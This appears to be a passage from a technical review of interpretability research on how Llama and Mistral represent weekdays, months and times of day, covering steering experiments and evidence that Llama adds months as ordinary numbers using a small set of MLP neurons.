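They used the sentence "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and measured Llama's activation at the day. Changing the hour moved the activation mostly along a separate direction, at 88° to the weekday plane, and only 0.2% of the variation between hours lay in that plane. Within the plane, early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, which agrees with the earlier finding.

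The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, a time just before midnight would lie about 26° from the middle of its day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size, so even the small shifts may not represent the time.

Steering gave a clearer answer. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the hour that Llama predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along the direction that separates late from early times, with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. Llama therefore has a representation of the time of day that lies off the ring and affects its predictions.

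Uncertainty between two days is another candidate. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the days, and read the activation at the full stop. As the preference became more even, activations moved towards the centre along the spoke of one of the two days, not around the ring. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain.

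This result is clearest for days that are two or three apart. For Monday and Wednesday, the activations formed two groups, one aligned with each day, rather than pointing towards Tuesday as an equal mixture would. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for pairs such as Monday and Tuesday, where continuity would be most plausible. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave similar results.

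The broadest search used 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The activations formed seven separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed a shift that the preceding text caused in all seven days at once. To remove it, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. Before the subtraction, activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the arcs seemed full. The subtraction reduced this distance to 0.23, which shows that the shift caused most of the scatter.

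Rotating all seven points around their centre leaves their average unchanged, so the subtraction would not have hidden a rotation. The analysis could still miss a rare kind of text that rotates them. The activations also come from layer 28, while the sensitivity map is for layer 2. On the arithmetic questions, changing the weekday's activation that late no longer affected the answer. The clusters show how Llama arranges the days at layer 28, but later layers may make little use of that arrangement.

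These experiments count against continuity only for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays take only seven values, and suggest testing a continuous quantity such as colour. In an experiment closer to this, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and fitted a curve through its activations for different positions of the car. Moving the activations along the curve made the car in the predicted frames move smoothly uphill, while moving them in a straight line produced a blurred car. So in that network, points on the curve between two car positions correspond to intermediate positions.

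### Adding months as ordinary numbers

The claim that the model rotates the circle needs a different test, because a model could rotate it in whole-day steps without using the arcs between days. Engels and colleagues found a hint of rotation in Mistral. They took the layer 25 activation at the last token and removed everything that depended on the day alone or on the number of days to add alone. In what remained, the answers formed a clear circle. They suggested that the model might use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

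In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They conclude that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same machinery for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

They first located the calculation by searching for small subspaces whose contents they could copy from one prompt to another. Up to the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately at the last token, with over 95% success. Immediately after that MLP, they could replace the answer but could no longer change the starting month cleanly, so the model had apparently combined the two inputs there. They could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition.

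The next experiment distinguishes ordinary addition from rotation. On a circle of twelve months, 2 and 14 are the same point, so a model that rotated around it would not distinguish them. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14, not 2. Across the months questions, it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never output a month. In the other direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February".

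Even some wrong answers fit this account. On questions the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied result was still the right sum in 63% of the interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert 30 into June. *Arithmetic in the Wild* also reports that Llama answered every months question correctly if the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. On a circle, passing December should be no harder than any other step. Larger sums also tend to involve adding more months, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

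The addition does use circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, follow the decimal system. On the circle with period 10, 14 is at 144° and 2 is at 72°. Together, the periods identify the sum, much as several frequencies do in the networks that learn modular addition. Feucht and colleagues fitted these circles on ordinary sums and used them to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the circles' radius ten times larger for the steering to work, so other parts of the activation probably carry some of the same information.

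They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer-18 MLP. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 read one input through the gate and the other through the second linear map. Because SwiGLU multiplies the outputs of the gate and this map, these neurons can combine two angles more directly than ReLU units can.

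These findings are compatible with the interventions on the circle. Changing August's position on the circle changes which month the model converts into a number, which changes the answer however the model then adds. The later circle of answers may come from converting the sum back into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that conversion, and they studied only addition in one model, so Mistral could still rotate its circle, and Llama might use a different method for a question such as "what month is four months before July?"

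### Seven regions and activation patterns

The spokes are stable regions rather than linear regions, because Llama and Mistral use SwiGLU and GPT-2 XL uses GELU, and neither is piecewise linear. The spokes look like a partition of the weekday plane into seven pieces, one for each day, and resemble the wedges of a ReLU layer without biases.

None of these studies recorded which gates change sign as an activation moves around the ring. One could record this with the method that earlier work used to count sign changes along the path between two prompts. If most of the changes occurred on the seven arcs, the spokes would be related to the gates' activation patterns. Each spoke would probably still contain many patterns, as other plateaus seem to, so it would be less like a single region than like one of the groups of similar regions that Black and colleagues proposed.

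In the web excerpts, the preceding text can shift all seven days by a large fraction of the ring's radius, so the same point in the plane may correspond to Monday in one sentence and Tuesday in another. Gupta and colleagues made their sensitivity map by moving each prompt's activation relative to its own starting point and averaging over prompts. The map therefore describes positions relative to a sentence's own seven days, whereas a ReLU layer's regions are fixed in its input space.
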